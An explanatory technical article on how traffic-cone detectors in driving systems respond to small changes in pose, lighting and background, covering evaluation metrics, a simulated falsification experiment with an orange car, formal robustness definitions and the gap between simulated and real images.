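# How small changes in pose and appearance affect the detection of traffic cones and obstacles by driving systems

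## Traffic cones, object detectors and estimated distance

Traffic cones close off part of a road or warn drivers of a hazard. Self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems find cones with an object detector, a neural network that takes data from cameras or other sensors and outputs boxes around objects. Each box has a class, such as "car" or "traffic cone", and a confidence score. Planning software then steers around the detected objects or brakes for them. If the detector misses a cone and no other part of the system registers an obstacle there, the planner treats that part of the road as clear.

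Detectors that do well on average can still fail when a scene changes slightly, such as when a cone stands half a metre further left, a camera tilts by a degree after a bump, or a cloud covers the sun. In one published simulation experiment, a detector failed on cones when the car behind them was orange. Engineers test for this sensitivity by making a small, deliberate change to a scene, called a perturbation, and comparing the detector's output before and after. Many perturbations concern pose, which is the position (three coordinates) and orientation (three angles) of an object or a camera. Turning an upright cone about its own axis matters little because the cone looks much the same from every side, but knocking it over changes its whole outline.

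### The size of a cone in an image

Take a camera mounted 1.5 m above the road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a cone 0.7 m tall. The focal length sets the magnification:

height in the image = 1,000 pixels × 0.7 m ÷ distance

The cone is therefore 70 pixels tall at 10 m, 23 at 30 m and 12 at 60 m, where each pixel covers 6 cm of the cone. Many real cones are bigger. In the public driving dataset described in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the average cone is 0.41 m wide and 1.07 m tall, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026). That cone would be 36 pixels tall at 30 m in an image from the same camera.

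### From image to boxes

Suppose the 0.7 m cone stands 30 m away and is 23 pixels tall in the image. The first layers of the network turn the image into feature maps, which are coarse grids whose cells each hold numbers summarising the edges, colours and textures of one patch. *CAM3DNet* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a camera-only detector, uses four such maps, at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the input resolution. The cone is about six cells tall on the finest map but less than one cell tall on the coarsest, where its features mix with those of the road and whatever stands behind it. Many detectors also shrink the image first to save computing time. One version of CAM3DNet reduces images from 1,600 to 704 pixels wide, which would leave the cone about 10 pixels tall.

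The network uses the features to produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. *DenseBEV* (Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner, 2025), for example, divides the ground around the car into a grid of 200 by 200 cells and computes a box for each cell, which makes 40,000 candidates. Each candidate gets a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that ranks it against the others. The score need not be a true probability, because ordinary training does not guarantee that boxes scoring 0.8 are right eight times out of ten.

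Neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same cone, so the next step removes duplicates. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Dähling and colleagues use a strict limit of 0.1, but they apply it on the ground plane, where real objects rarely overlap. In the camera image, cones in a row seen along its length do overlap, so such a strict limit would delete real cones along with the duplicates.

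Finally, the software discards every box whose score falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.3. A cone whose score drops from 0.31 to 0.29 no longer reaches the planner, even though the network's output has barely changed.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Once the threshold is fixed, every box is either a true positive (it matches a real cone) or a false positive (a false alarm), and every cone without a matching box is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

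precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

If a road has 100 cones and the detector outputs 90 cone boxes, 80 of them correct, its precision is 89% (80/90) and its recall is 80% (80/100). Lowering the detector's confidence threshold finds more cones but usually produces more false alarms.

Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on one threshold. The evaluator sweeps the threshold from high to low, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. AP reaches 100% only if the detector finds every cone and ranks every correct box above every false alarm, so an AP of 85% does not mean that the detector finds 85% of cones. A car runs its detector at one threshold, and some researchers also report results at a single threshold. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection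 on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), a study of detecting road users from a bicycle, gives precision and recall at a score of 0.3 beside AP. It treats recall as the more critical of the two for vulnerable road users because a miss is worse than a false alarm.

AP reflects only whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one to count as a match. The translation error measures how close it is, as the distance in metres between the predicted and true centres of the object.

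### Where the distance comes from

A car needs to know a cone's distance to locate it on the road, but a camera image does not record distance directly. With a single camera, the network has to infer distance from cues such as the cone's apparent size and the point where it meets the road. Several cameras help where their views overlap, but on many cars they overlap little. The front and side cameras of the nuScenes cars each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so neighbouring views share only about 15 degrees and most cones are visible to only one camera at a time. Multi-camera detectors often also use earlier frames, which show the same cone from a different position as the car moves.

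Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses that bounce off surfaces. It produces a cloud of points, which are accurate to about 2 cm on the nuScenes cars but have no colour and are widely spaced at long range. Fusion detectors combine camera and lidar features before predicting boxes. Cars may also carry radar, which produces sparser points than lidar and locates them less precisely.

### Why cones are difficult

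Traffic cones are hard to detect because they are small, and their size affects each sensor differently. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams spread over 40 degrees of elevation. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are almost 0.7 m apart at a distance of 30 m, so only one beam, or occasionally two, will hit a 0.7 m cone. In Caesar and colleagues' first comparison, a camera detector reached 48.7% AP on cones and a lidar detector 30.8%, though the two were level when averaged over all classes. They describe cones as easy to see in images and easy to overlook in a lidar cloud, but add that the camera detector had also trained more heavily on rare classes.

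Cones are also thin and roughly triangular in outline. A triangle fills half of its bounding box, so roughly half the pixels in a cone's box are background, which is one reason to suspect that the background can affect the result. Other objects, including other cones, can hide a cone. *DGFusion* (2025), which combines cameras and lidar, lists cones alongside bicycles and pedestrians among the classes with many hard cases.

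Deniz and Koçyiğit measured how occlusion affects object detection. Their system was not trained on nuScenes. It finds objects with SAM3, a general model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, and places them with lidar. Between 15 and 30 m, across all ten classes, it located 87% of objects that were at least 80% visible and 59% of those less than 40% visible. For cones alone, SAM3 outlined 72.1% under the right name and another 13.7% under a wrong one, most often "barrier". A detector trained on labelled cones may confuse cones with barriers less often, but the result distinguishes mislabelled cones from cones that were not outlined, which a simple count of misses would combine.

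People also move cones around. Argoverse, another public driving dataset, includes "movable" in its definition of a construction cone. A car can use a map to work out where to expect a traffic light, but not a cone that a road crew put down an hour ago.

### The nuScenes scoring rules

Most published figures for cones come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and labelled with boxes twice per second. Interpreting these figures requires knowing the dataset's rules.

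A predicted cone matches a real one if their centres lie within a set distance on the ground plane. The evaluator computes AP at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and takes the mean. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance over IoU because a small position error can reduce a small object's IoU to zero. For example, shifting the box of an average cone sideways by its own width, 0.41 m, leaves no overlap. Under an IoU rule, a camera detector that found every cone but misplaced each by half a metre could score zero. The 4 m limit is lenient enough that a cone can count as found even if its predicted box lies in the next lane.

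The AP calculation also drops the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because they are noisy. Translation error uses only boxes matched within 2 m, so it cannot exceed 2 m and excludes missed cones. Cones get no orientation score because their orientation is not well defined.

Two exclusions from the scores matter for safety. Cones are scored only within 30 m of the car, compared with 50 m for vehicles, and a car at 100 km/h covers 30 m in about 1.1 seconds. Even for detectors that use only cameras, the scores also leave out labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, including some of the cones that are hardest to detect.

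### Accuracy on unperturbed data

The best detectors now do well on cones in ordinary recordings. The figures below are all for the nuScenes validation scenes. The lidar figures come from *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which added ST-Fusion, a method for combining successive lidar scans, to four existing detectors. The highest figure comes from *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector that uses both cameras and lidar.

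| Detector | Sensors | Cone AP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | 31.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 69.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| TransFusion-L with ST-Fusion | Lidar | 75.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 58.4% | Dähling and colleagues |
| DenseBEV | Cameras | 63.5% | Dähling and colleagues |
| MambaFusion | Cameras and lidar | 85.6% | Narayanan and colleagues |

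MambaFusion's translation error for cones is 0.175 m. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two different averages over all classes, 0.222 m and 0.618 m, for what appears to be the same model on the same scenes. The cone figure corresponds to the lower average, and the average on the separate test scenes is similar, at 0.248 m. DenseBEV has no published translation error for cones, but its strongest version averages 0.615 m over all classes.

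Much of the gap between cameras and fusion probably comes from errors in locating cones, more than from failures to detect them. Deniz and Koçyiğit kept the image outlines fixed and changed only the source of distance. AP averaged over all classes was 18.3% with distance inferred from images and 29.8% with distance from lidar. Newer camera detectors are getting better at locating cones. CAM3DNet's cone AP is 4.1 points above that of StreamPETR, an earlier camera detector, and the lead grows to 5.75 points at the 1 m matching limit.

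### What a high average leaves unmeasured

These numbers don't measure how a detector responds to a small change. The dataset contains each moment only once. Successive frames show the same cone from slightly different places, but distance, angle, light and background all change together, and no two frames differ only in, for example, the colour of a parked car. Of two detectors with the same AP, one may therefore miss only cones that are almost completely hidden, while the other misses cones in plain view against certain backgrounds.

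Low-confidence detections can also raise AP. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered the minimum score from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes of all classes nearly doubled, from 143,012 to 277,291, and cone AP rose by 5.2 points. Weak boxes at the bottom of the ranking lower AP by almost nothing and sometimes match a real cone. So if a change of light cuts a cone's score from 0.6 to 0.25, the detection may still count towards AP, even though a car with a threshold of 0.3 would discard it.

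Failures in rare situations barely change a detector's average score. Suppose one cone in 500 stands in front of an orange car, and a detector misses all of these cones. Its recall falls by 0.2 percentage points, and its AP by about as much. When Pang and colleagues trained the same network three times, changing only the random seed, AP averaged over all classes varied by more than that, 0.28 points.

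## A complete test of one cone detector in simulation

The orange-car failure comes from an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) uses it to demonstrate the VerifAI toolkit, which is free and searches simulations for scenes in which a system violates a safety requirement. This search is called falsification, and each violating scene is a counterexample. The test was closed-loop, so the network's output steered the simulated car and an incorrect bounding box could lead to a crash. The experiment is old and small by current standards, but it covers the whole procedure, from building a scene to proposing repairs.

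### The car and its task

A broken-down car blocks a lane, and three cones stand in front of it. The test car starts from rest in the same lane and has to move into the next lane without hitting anything. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, the drive takes place in a model of downtown Berkeley in Webots, a robot simulator, and each run covers about 16 seconds.

The car's software first keeps to its lane, using ordinary image processing to find the markings, while a neural network based on squeezeDet, a small, fast detector from 2016, looks for cones and estimates their distance. When the estimate drops below 15 m, the software switches to a lane change that the team designed in advance, then returns to lane keeping. The tutorial treats the network as a warning to a human driver, so the software waits for a set reaction time before starting the lane change.

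The decision to change lanes therefore depends only on the estimated distance. Dreossi and colleagues describe no second sensor to check this estimate and no emergency brake.

### Generating the starting scene

The team built its scenes with Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, designed for this purpose. A Scenic program describes a whole family of scenes. It fixes some properties, gives a range or probability distribution for others, and then draws as many concrete scenes as the user wants. A simplified program for the cone scene, with invented numbers, could look like this:

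```
ego = Car
Cone offset by (-1, 1) @ (25, 35)
Car offset by (-0.5, 0.5) @ (38, 42),
    facing (-30, 30) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The first line creates the test car, whose camera supplies the images. It gives no position, so Scenic uses the default for cars, which is a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line puts a cone 25 to 35 m ahead of the test car and up to 1 m to either side. Each pair of numbers in brackets is a range of equally likely values (newer versions of Scenic write `Range(25, 35)`). The last two lines place the broken-down car behind the cone, turned by up to 30 degrees from the direction of the road. Users can also add conditions, such as a maximum distance between two objects, and Scenic rejects scenes that break them.

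Placing objects completely at random would be simpler, but Fremont and colleagues point out that it produces cars that face sideways or overlap each other. A failure in such a scene would be weak evidence of a problem in real driving.

The team used Scenic only to generate the starting scene for the cone experiment. *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghosh, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one of the toolkit's developers, shows three generated scenes. The team picked the third and searched for small changes to it that would make the car fail.

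### What the search could change

The search could vary the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's cruising speed and reaction time. The papers give no ranges. VerifAI's *Basic Usage*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, has example settings for the same kind of scene, though the published run may have used others:

| Factor | Example range |
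|---|---|
| Test car's starting position | ±0.05 along one axis |
| Cruising speed | 10 to 20 |
| Reaction time | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Position of the cones | ±0.25 along each of three axes |
| Orientation of the broken-down car | 5.70 to 6.28 radians, a span of 33 degrees |
| Colour of the broken-down car | red 0.5 to 1, green 0.25 to 0.75, blue 0 to 0.5 |

The page gives no units, but the distances are presumably in metres and the reaction times in seconds. Three more settings, one per cone, seem from their names to control whether a cone has fallen over, which brings the total to 13 numbers.

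Unlike the other parameters, cruising speed and reaction time are properties of the car. They affect whether the car can recover from a mistake, but not what the camera sees from a given spot.

For each run, the search picks a value for every factor, Webots simulates the drive with those values, and a monitor scores the car's path. Ghosh used a search method that learns from these scores to pick values closer to those that scored badly. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, the guide to a newer Berkeley benchmark, describes the same loop of choosing, simulating and scoring.

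### Turning a safety requirement into a number

A score of "crash" or "no crash" would tell the search nothing about which safe runs came close to failing. The team therefore wrote its requirement in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold and when, which software can convert into a graded score. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of slides by another of the developers, gives the conversion for a minimum distance δ:

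requirement: at every time from 0 to τ, distance to the obstacle > δ

robustness value: the smallest value of (distance − δ) between times 0 and τ

The robustness value is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Suppose δ is 2 m and the car passes a cone at 10 m/s. In these two invented runs, the simulator records the distance every half second:

| Time | Distance in run A | Distance in run B |
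|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 5.4 m | 5.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.6 m | 1.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 5.6 m | 5.1 m |
| Robustness value | 2.6 − 2 = +0.6 m | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 m |

Run A is safe and run B is a counterexample, even though B never touches the cone. A third run that scored +0.1 m would also pass, but searching near it would be more useful than searching near A.

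These distances must be the true ones, taken from the simulator. If the monitor used the network's estimates instead, an error in them could both cause a violation and hide it.

The test also has to record distances often enough. At 10 m/s, the car covers 5 m between readings. If the readings in run B had come a quarter of a second later, the closest reading would have been about 2.7 m, and the run would have passed. With a reading every 0.05 seconds, the car moves only 0.5 m between readings.

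The cone experiment also required that the car not overshoot while changing lanes. When a run must meet two requirements, its robustness value is the smaller of the values for each requirement. If run A came within 0.2 m of the overshoot limit, its value would fall from +0.6 m to +0.2 m.

The results also depend on δ, for which Dreossi and colleagues give no value. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), which tests an emergency braking system with a more recent network, sets the minimum distance at 5 m. With δ set to 5 m, run A would score −2.4 m.

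### The crash with the orange car

The search found scenes in which the car crashed. In one that Dreossi and colleagues illustrate, the broken-down car is orange, and the network detected it instead of the cones. According to Ghosh's thesis and Seshia's slides, the true distance was 30 m and the network's estimate was 14.5 m.

The software began the lane change because the estimate of 14.5 m was below the 15 m limit. With a correct estimate, the car would have driven another 15 m first. Ghosh explains that starting early was a problem because the manoeuvre assumed a speed of at least 15 m/s, and the car was still accelerating from rest. It completed only part of the lane change and crashed.

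A rough calculation shows how an early start can leave a lane change incomplete. Suppose the manoeuvre is a fixed sequence of steering angles that moves the car 3.5 m sideways at the intended speed. At a lower speed the car turns less in the same time, and it also travels less far in the new direction, so the sideways movement shrinks with the square of the speed. Under constant acceleration from rest, the square of the speed is proportional to the distance covered. If the car starts 60 m from the cones and would reach the intended speed 15 m before them, it should cover 45 m before turning. A false reading at 30 m makes it turn after only 30 m, and it moves sideways by

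3.5 m × 30 ÷ 45 = 2.3 m

A car 1.8 m wide would then still stick out about 0.3 m into the blocked lane. The calculation leaves out any speed the car gains during the manoeuvre.

The 14.5 m figure may come from the size of the box. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) estimated distance from the size of the cone's box in a related braking test in Webots. If the 2019 lane-change test did the same, a car mistaken for a cone would seem much too close. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a car 1.45 m tall is 48 pixels tall at 30 m, and a 0.7 m cone looks that tall at 14.5 m. The exact match is partly luck, because the height of the simulated cones is unknown and the car stood somewhat behind them, but one would expect an error of this size.

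Dreossi and colleagues explained the crash differently in their February 2019 preprint of the paper. They wrote that the network could not detect cones in front of an orange car, so the test car began its lane change too late and hit the broken-down car. The final paper has the same pictures but says that the lane change began too early. The later account is more credible, since the thesis and the slides both support it with specific distances. In both accounts the network misses the cones, but in the later one it also detects a false cone, which triggered the lane change. A test that counted only missed cones would therefore have recorded the error without explaining the crash.

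### Two proposed repairs

Seshia's slides propose two repairs. The first is to retrain the network on images from the counterexamples, so that it learns to tell orange cars from cones. The second is to correct the controller's assumption about speed and redesign the manoeuvre. For example, the controller could check the car's speed before changing lanes, or use a lane change that also works at low speed.

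The repairs address different faults. If the team only retrained the network, the controller would still fail whenever it had to change lanes slowly, as it might for a real cone close to the starting point. A redesigned controller would still receive wrong distances from the unrepaired network, and the next error might make a cone seem too far away instead of too close. Ghosh reports that the team updated the controller and retrained the network, but gives no results for the repaired car.

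### How strong the evidence is

One crash proves that this network and this controller can fail together in this scene, but it doesn't show how often they fail. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives a failure rate for the cone experiment. The paper's figure of 38 failures in 1,000 runs comes from a different test, in which a network balances a pole on a cart. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021), a later study with the same toolkit, reports that TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along a runway, violated its requirement in 45% of about 4,000 simulations.

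The evidence that colour matters is weaker than the picture of the orange car suggests. Ghosh analysed all the counterexamples and found that the main cause of failure was a low cruising speed combined with a long reaction time. This may be because the manoeuvre assumes a speed of 15 m/s, while the example settings allow speeds from 10 to 20. If those speeds are also in m/s, half of the range is too slow, and the lane change could fail even with a perfect detector.

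The example colours are also a poor basis for comparison. They centre on a light brown and include pure orange, but they exclude white, silver and blue, which all need more blue than the range allows. A search with these settings could find a failure with an orange car but would never try a silver one. The tutorial version also stops after 20 simulations by default, which is far too few to separate the effects of 13 numbers that all change at once.

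The team tested one network in one simulator, starting from one scene. A detector that also uses lidar would measure the distance to the orange car directly, so it might avoid the 14.5 m error even if it still called the car a cone. The simulation alone cannot establish whether failures of this kind also occur on real roads.

### Isolating the effect of colour

To find out whether colour caused the error, an engineer would return to the failing scene and change only the colour of the car. Scenic suits this well because the scene is a program. Fremont and colleagues recommend debugging this way, by reproducing the failure and then varying some features while holding others fixed. Seshia and colleagues describe a similar follow-up for TaxiNet. Its errors varied with the time of day, and further experiments traced them to the aircraft's own shadow.

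For the cones, the comparison should begin with still images and leave out the controller, so that cruising speed and reaction time cannot affect the result. Four versions of each image are enough to separate the two published explanations:

| | Orange car | Silver car |
|---|---|---|
| **Cones present** | Does the network find the cones? | Does the network find the cones? |
| **Cones removed** | Does it report a cone anyway? | Does it report a cone anyway? |

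If the network finds the cones in front of the silver car but misses them in front of the orange one, colour matters in that scene. The bottom row, where the road has no cones, helps to show why. If the network reports a cone on the orange car there, it is mistaking the car for a cone, as in the final paper. If it reports nothing there and misses the cones only in front of the orange car, the cones are probably blending into the background, which would fit the preprint.

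The result from a single scene could still be due to chance, so the engineer should repeat the comparison in many scenes drawn from the same program. Suppose that in 100 scenes the network finds the cones with both cars in 80, misses them with both in 4, misses them only with the orange car in 14, and misses them only with the silver car in 2. It then misses the cones in 18% of the orange images and 6% of the silver ones. Only the 16 scenes where the results differ help show whether colour matters. If colour made no difference, the miss in each of these scenes would be equally likely to occur with either car, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

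Two closed-loop runs can then show whether the error caused the crash. Both use the failing scene with the orange car, the same cruising speed and the same reaction time, but in the second run the controller receives the true distance instead of the network's estimate. If the car crashes in both runs, correcting the distance is not enough to prevent the crash, and the engineer should look at the controller first.

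## Defining a small change and producing the test images

If only a car's color changes, from silver to orange, the correct answer is obvious because the cones stay where they are. Most perturbations need more thought, so before producing any images, an engineer has to write down which scenes the test covers, how far each property may change, and which outputs count as failures.

### A general definition of robustness

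Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fitted many published definitions into one pattern. It starts from an input x. The network fails at x if someone can find a changed input x* that meets three conditions:

- Admissibility: x* belongs to the set of inputs that the test allows.
- Distance: x* is close to x, usually in the sense that μ(x, x*) ≤ α, where μ measures the difference and α is the limit.
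- Target behaviour: the network's behaviour changes by at least β.

In a cone test, x could be an image of a cone 20 m ahead, and the admissible images would be those in which the cone stands on the road. A failure could then be an image in which the cone has moved by at most α = 0.3 m and the detector's distance estimate is off by at least β = 0.5 m. An engineer can also fix α and look for the largest error, or fix β and look for the smallest movement that causes an error of at least β.

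Much of the early research measured μ in pixel values. That works well for faint noise added by an attacker, but poorly for a moving cone. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a cone at 20 m that moves 0.3 m sideways shifts by 15 pixels, roughly its own width. If μ is the number of changed pixels, this small movement is a bigger change than deleting the cone.

Dreossi and colleagues therefore include definitions based on the distance between scenes. A renderer R turns a scene description s, which lists positions, colours and lighting, into an image R(s). The distance between two descriptions, d(s, s′), is in metres or degrees. The search that found the orange car worked this way.

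### Local, global and probabilistic robustness

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one scene, s₀. If f is the detector and δ the largest allowed change, it requires:

for every s′ with d(s₀, s′) ≤ δ: f(R(s′)) = f(R(s₀))

Suppose the detector f outputs only "cone found" or "no cone found". If it finds a cone at 20 m, robustness requires it to find the cone at every position within 0.3 m of that spot. This requirement does not cover a cone at 25 m or the same cone at dusk. Most work on proving robustness uses this kind of definition, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

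Global robustness extends the requirement to all pairs of nearby scenes:

for every s and s′ with d(s, s′) ≤ δ: f(R(s′)) = f(R(s))

No useful cone detector can satisfy this formula. If a cone slides behind a parked car one centimetre at a time, the detector finds it at the start and correctly finds nothing at the end. Its output must therefore switch between two neighbouring positions, and that pair violates the formula. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, also consider the global definition too strong for practical networks. They consider the local definition too weak because it covers only the chosen inputs, and too strong because a single very unlikely input can violate it.

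Their alternative is probabilistic robustness. It applies to a continuous output, such as the confidence score, and draws pairs of scenes at random from the conditions the car will meet:

Pr( |f(R(s′)) − f(R(s))| ≤ k × d(s, s′), given that d(s, s′) ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

With k = 0.5 per metre, a cone's score must change by no more than 0.1 when the cone moves 0.2 m. With ε = 0.01, at least 99% of nearby pairs must stay within their limit.

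A simpler version is the proportion of random changes around one input that leave the output the same. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) uses this as its basic definition. If the detector finds the cone at 970 of 1,000 random positions near s₀, the estimate is 97%. Averaging over many starting scenes gives a global figure, but it can hide a cluster of failures. For example, nine scenes at 100% and one at 70% also average 97%. Zhao lists measures that focus on the worst cases, such as conditional value at risk, which averages only a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If that share is one tenth, the result for these ten scenes is 70%.

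Whether to use the worst case or a proportion depends on what causes the changes. Zhao associates the worst case with security, where an attacker looks for the one input that fails, and proportions with safety under ordinary conditions. People do not normally arrange cones to fool a car, which favours proportions. However, a proportion is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of changes, and the same conditions can affect many cars in a row. If a detector fails when the sun is low behind the cones, every car that passes while the light lasts may fail to detect them, even if such light is rare over a year.

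There is little direct evidence on how small changes in pose and appearance affect object detectors. Zhao tabulates 15 papers, of which two used semantic perturbations such as rotation and none tested an object detector.

### When the correct output changes

A test can reasonably require identical outputs when a parked car changes colour, but not when a cone moves. When a cone 0.7 m tall moves from 20 m away to 18 m, its image grows from 35 to 39 pixels tall, and the point where it meets the road moves from 75 to 83 pixels below the horizon. The detector's box should therefore grow and move down, and the estimated distance should fall by 2 m. Equivariance is the property that the output changes in step with the input. A detector that reported 20 m both times would pass a test for identical outputs, even though its second estimate would be wrong by 2 m.

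The remedy is to compare each output with the true value g(s), which a simulator can supply:

for every s′ with d(s₀, s′) ≤ δ: |f(R(s′)) − g(s′)| ≤ β

This limits the error but can still hide a weak response to the change. Suppose β is 0.5 m and the detector reports 19.5 m for the cone at 20 m and 18.5 m for the cone at 18 m. Both outputs pass, although the detector registered only half of the movement. Comparing the two changes reveals the problem:

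|[f(R(s′)) − f(R(s₀))] − [g(s′) − g(s₀)]| = |−1 m − (−2 m)| = 1 m

A detector that always reads 1 m too far has the opposite result. It fails on error, but its estimates change by the right amount when the distance changes. Subtracting 1 m from each estimate would fix it, whereas the detector with the weak response needs a better way of estimating distance.

### Moving the cone, the camera or the image

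A "pose change" can mean moving the cone, moving the camera, or shifting the finished image with software. In the examples below, a 0.7 m cone starts 20 m ahead of the camera, with a parked car 40 m ahead.

| Change | Effect on the image | Correct distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The cone moves 1 m nearer | The cone grows from 35 to 37 pixels; the parked car does not change | 19 m |
| The camera moves 1 m forward | The cone grows by the same amount, and the parked car grows slightly too | 19 m |
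| The camera moves 0.2 m sideways | The cone shifts by 10 pixels and the parked car by 5 | 20 m |
| The camera tilts down by 1° | Everything moves up by about 17 pixels | 20 m |
| Software shifts the image up by 17 pixels | Everything moves up by 17 pixels, leaving an empty strip at the bottom | 20 m, if the shift represents a tilt |

The choice between these methods depends mainly on the background. Moving the cone or the camera sideways changes which part of the parked car lies behind the cone, but shifting the image does not. Shifting therefore cannot show whether an orange door behind the cone causes a miss. It can show whether the output depends on where the cone falls on the network's grid of cells, and it is a fair substitute for a small camera tilt. For example, *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) imitates a pitch of 2 to 3 degrees by cropping images up to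 30 pixels off centre.

Test reports should also state whether the rest of the car moves with the camera. If a camera comes loose and tilts, it no longer lines up with the lidar, but if the whole car pitches, the two sensors stay aligned.

### Setting ranges from physical causes

A range of changes is easiest to defend when it comes from a measured cause. Camera pitch, the up-and-down tilt, is a good example. *Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2021) notes that bumps and slopes commonly change a car camera's pose, and that existing single-camera methods had neglected this.

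Braking tilts the car too. Anderson and Anderson (2008), in *Motor Vehicle Pitch Associated With Hard Brake Application*, braked seven vehicles hard from at least 64 km/h. On most of them, the front bumper dipped by 5.6 to 9.9 cm and the rear bumper rose by 9.9 to 10.9 cm. Taking the largest of these figures for a car 4.7 m long gives:

pitch = (0.099 m + 0.109 m) ÷ 4.7 m = 0.044 radians = 2.5°

In their figures for hard acceleration, all but two larger vehicles pitch by at most 1.2° in the other direction, so the range should not be symmetrical. Newer cars may pitch less. Young, Gish and Siegmund (2024), in *Front Bumper Dive During Maximum Braking of ABS-Equipped Vehicles*, measured front dips of 4.3 to 6.3 cm for recent sedans and 7.8 to 9.1 cm for minivans and crossovers. Even so, 2.5° is a large change for a detector because it moves the image by 44 pixels, more than the height of the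 cone at 20 m.

Time of day is better expressed as the height of the sun, because four in the afternoon is full daylight in June and dusk in December. At 50° north, the noon sun is about 63° above the horizon at midsummer and 17° at midwinter.

Cone placement depends on the road crew, so the engineer should measure it at real work sites. The placement and tilt ranges in this example table are assumptions.

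| Factor | Physical cause | Example range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone position along the road | Placement by hand, knocks from traffic | ±0.3 m | Assumed |
| Cone position across the road | Placement by hand, knocks from traffic | ±0.2 m | Assumed |
| Cone tilt | Sloping surface, stones under the base | 0° to 5° | Assumed |
| Camera pitch | Braking and acceleration | 2.5° down to 1.2° up | Calculated from bumper measurements |
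| Camera height | Passengers and luggage | 0 to 3 cm lower | Bumper measurements by Anderson and Anderson |
| Height of the sun | Time of day and season | 0° to 63° | Calculated for 50° north |
| Colour of the car behind | Different vehicles | A list of common paint colours | Sales or traffic counts |

A fallen cone is missing from the table because it is a different scene, not a small change. It needs its own tests.

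Dividing each change by its limit puts metres and degrees on one scale. If the cone moves 0.15 m along the road (half its limit) and the camera pitches down by 0.5° (a fifth of its limit), the scaled changes are 0.5 and 0.2, and d(s, s′) can be the larger of the two, 0.5. The values must also be able to occur together. A car pitches down by 2.5° only while it brakes hard, so a closed-loop test should not combine that pitch with a constant speed.

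Testing only the ends of each range is not enough, because a model can fail between them. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) rendered 3D objects from many angles and recorded the scores of image classifiers, which name the object in a picture without locating it. For one classifier, InceptionV3, a small change of angle cut the score for a teapot from 100% to almost 0%. Its scores also dropped suddenly in the middle of ranges where it was otherwise confident. These were old networks and isolated objects, so the size of the effect may not be the same for cones on a road. But testing every combination of ten values for each of the seven factors above would take ten million images.

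### Simulated images

A 3D simulator gives exact control over the scene, as in the cone experiment, but detectors respond differently to rendered images and photographs.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on matched scenes in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*. They rebuilt recorded drives from two South Korean districts in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place, and replaced each recorded vehicle with the most similar model in the simulator's library. They also trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the rendered images look like photographs. They then tested three detectors, all trained on real images, on the recorded, rendered and diffusion-processed versions. The table gives the detectors' AP, averaged over cars, buses and trucks.

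| Detector | Real images | Simulator images | After the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2% | 24.8% | 32.0% |
| DETR3D | 53.4% | 30.8% | 37.0% |
| PETR | 60.4% | 31.1% | 35.5% |

In Lim and colleagues' tests, which included no cones, the detectors kept only 48% to 58% of their average precision (AP) on the simulator images. Part of the loss came from differences in box position rather than appearance, because Lim and colleagues scored the outputs against the real vehicles' boxes, whose corners were on average 0.57 m from those of the simulated boxes.

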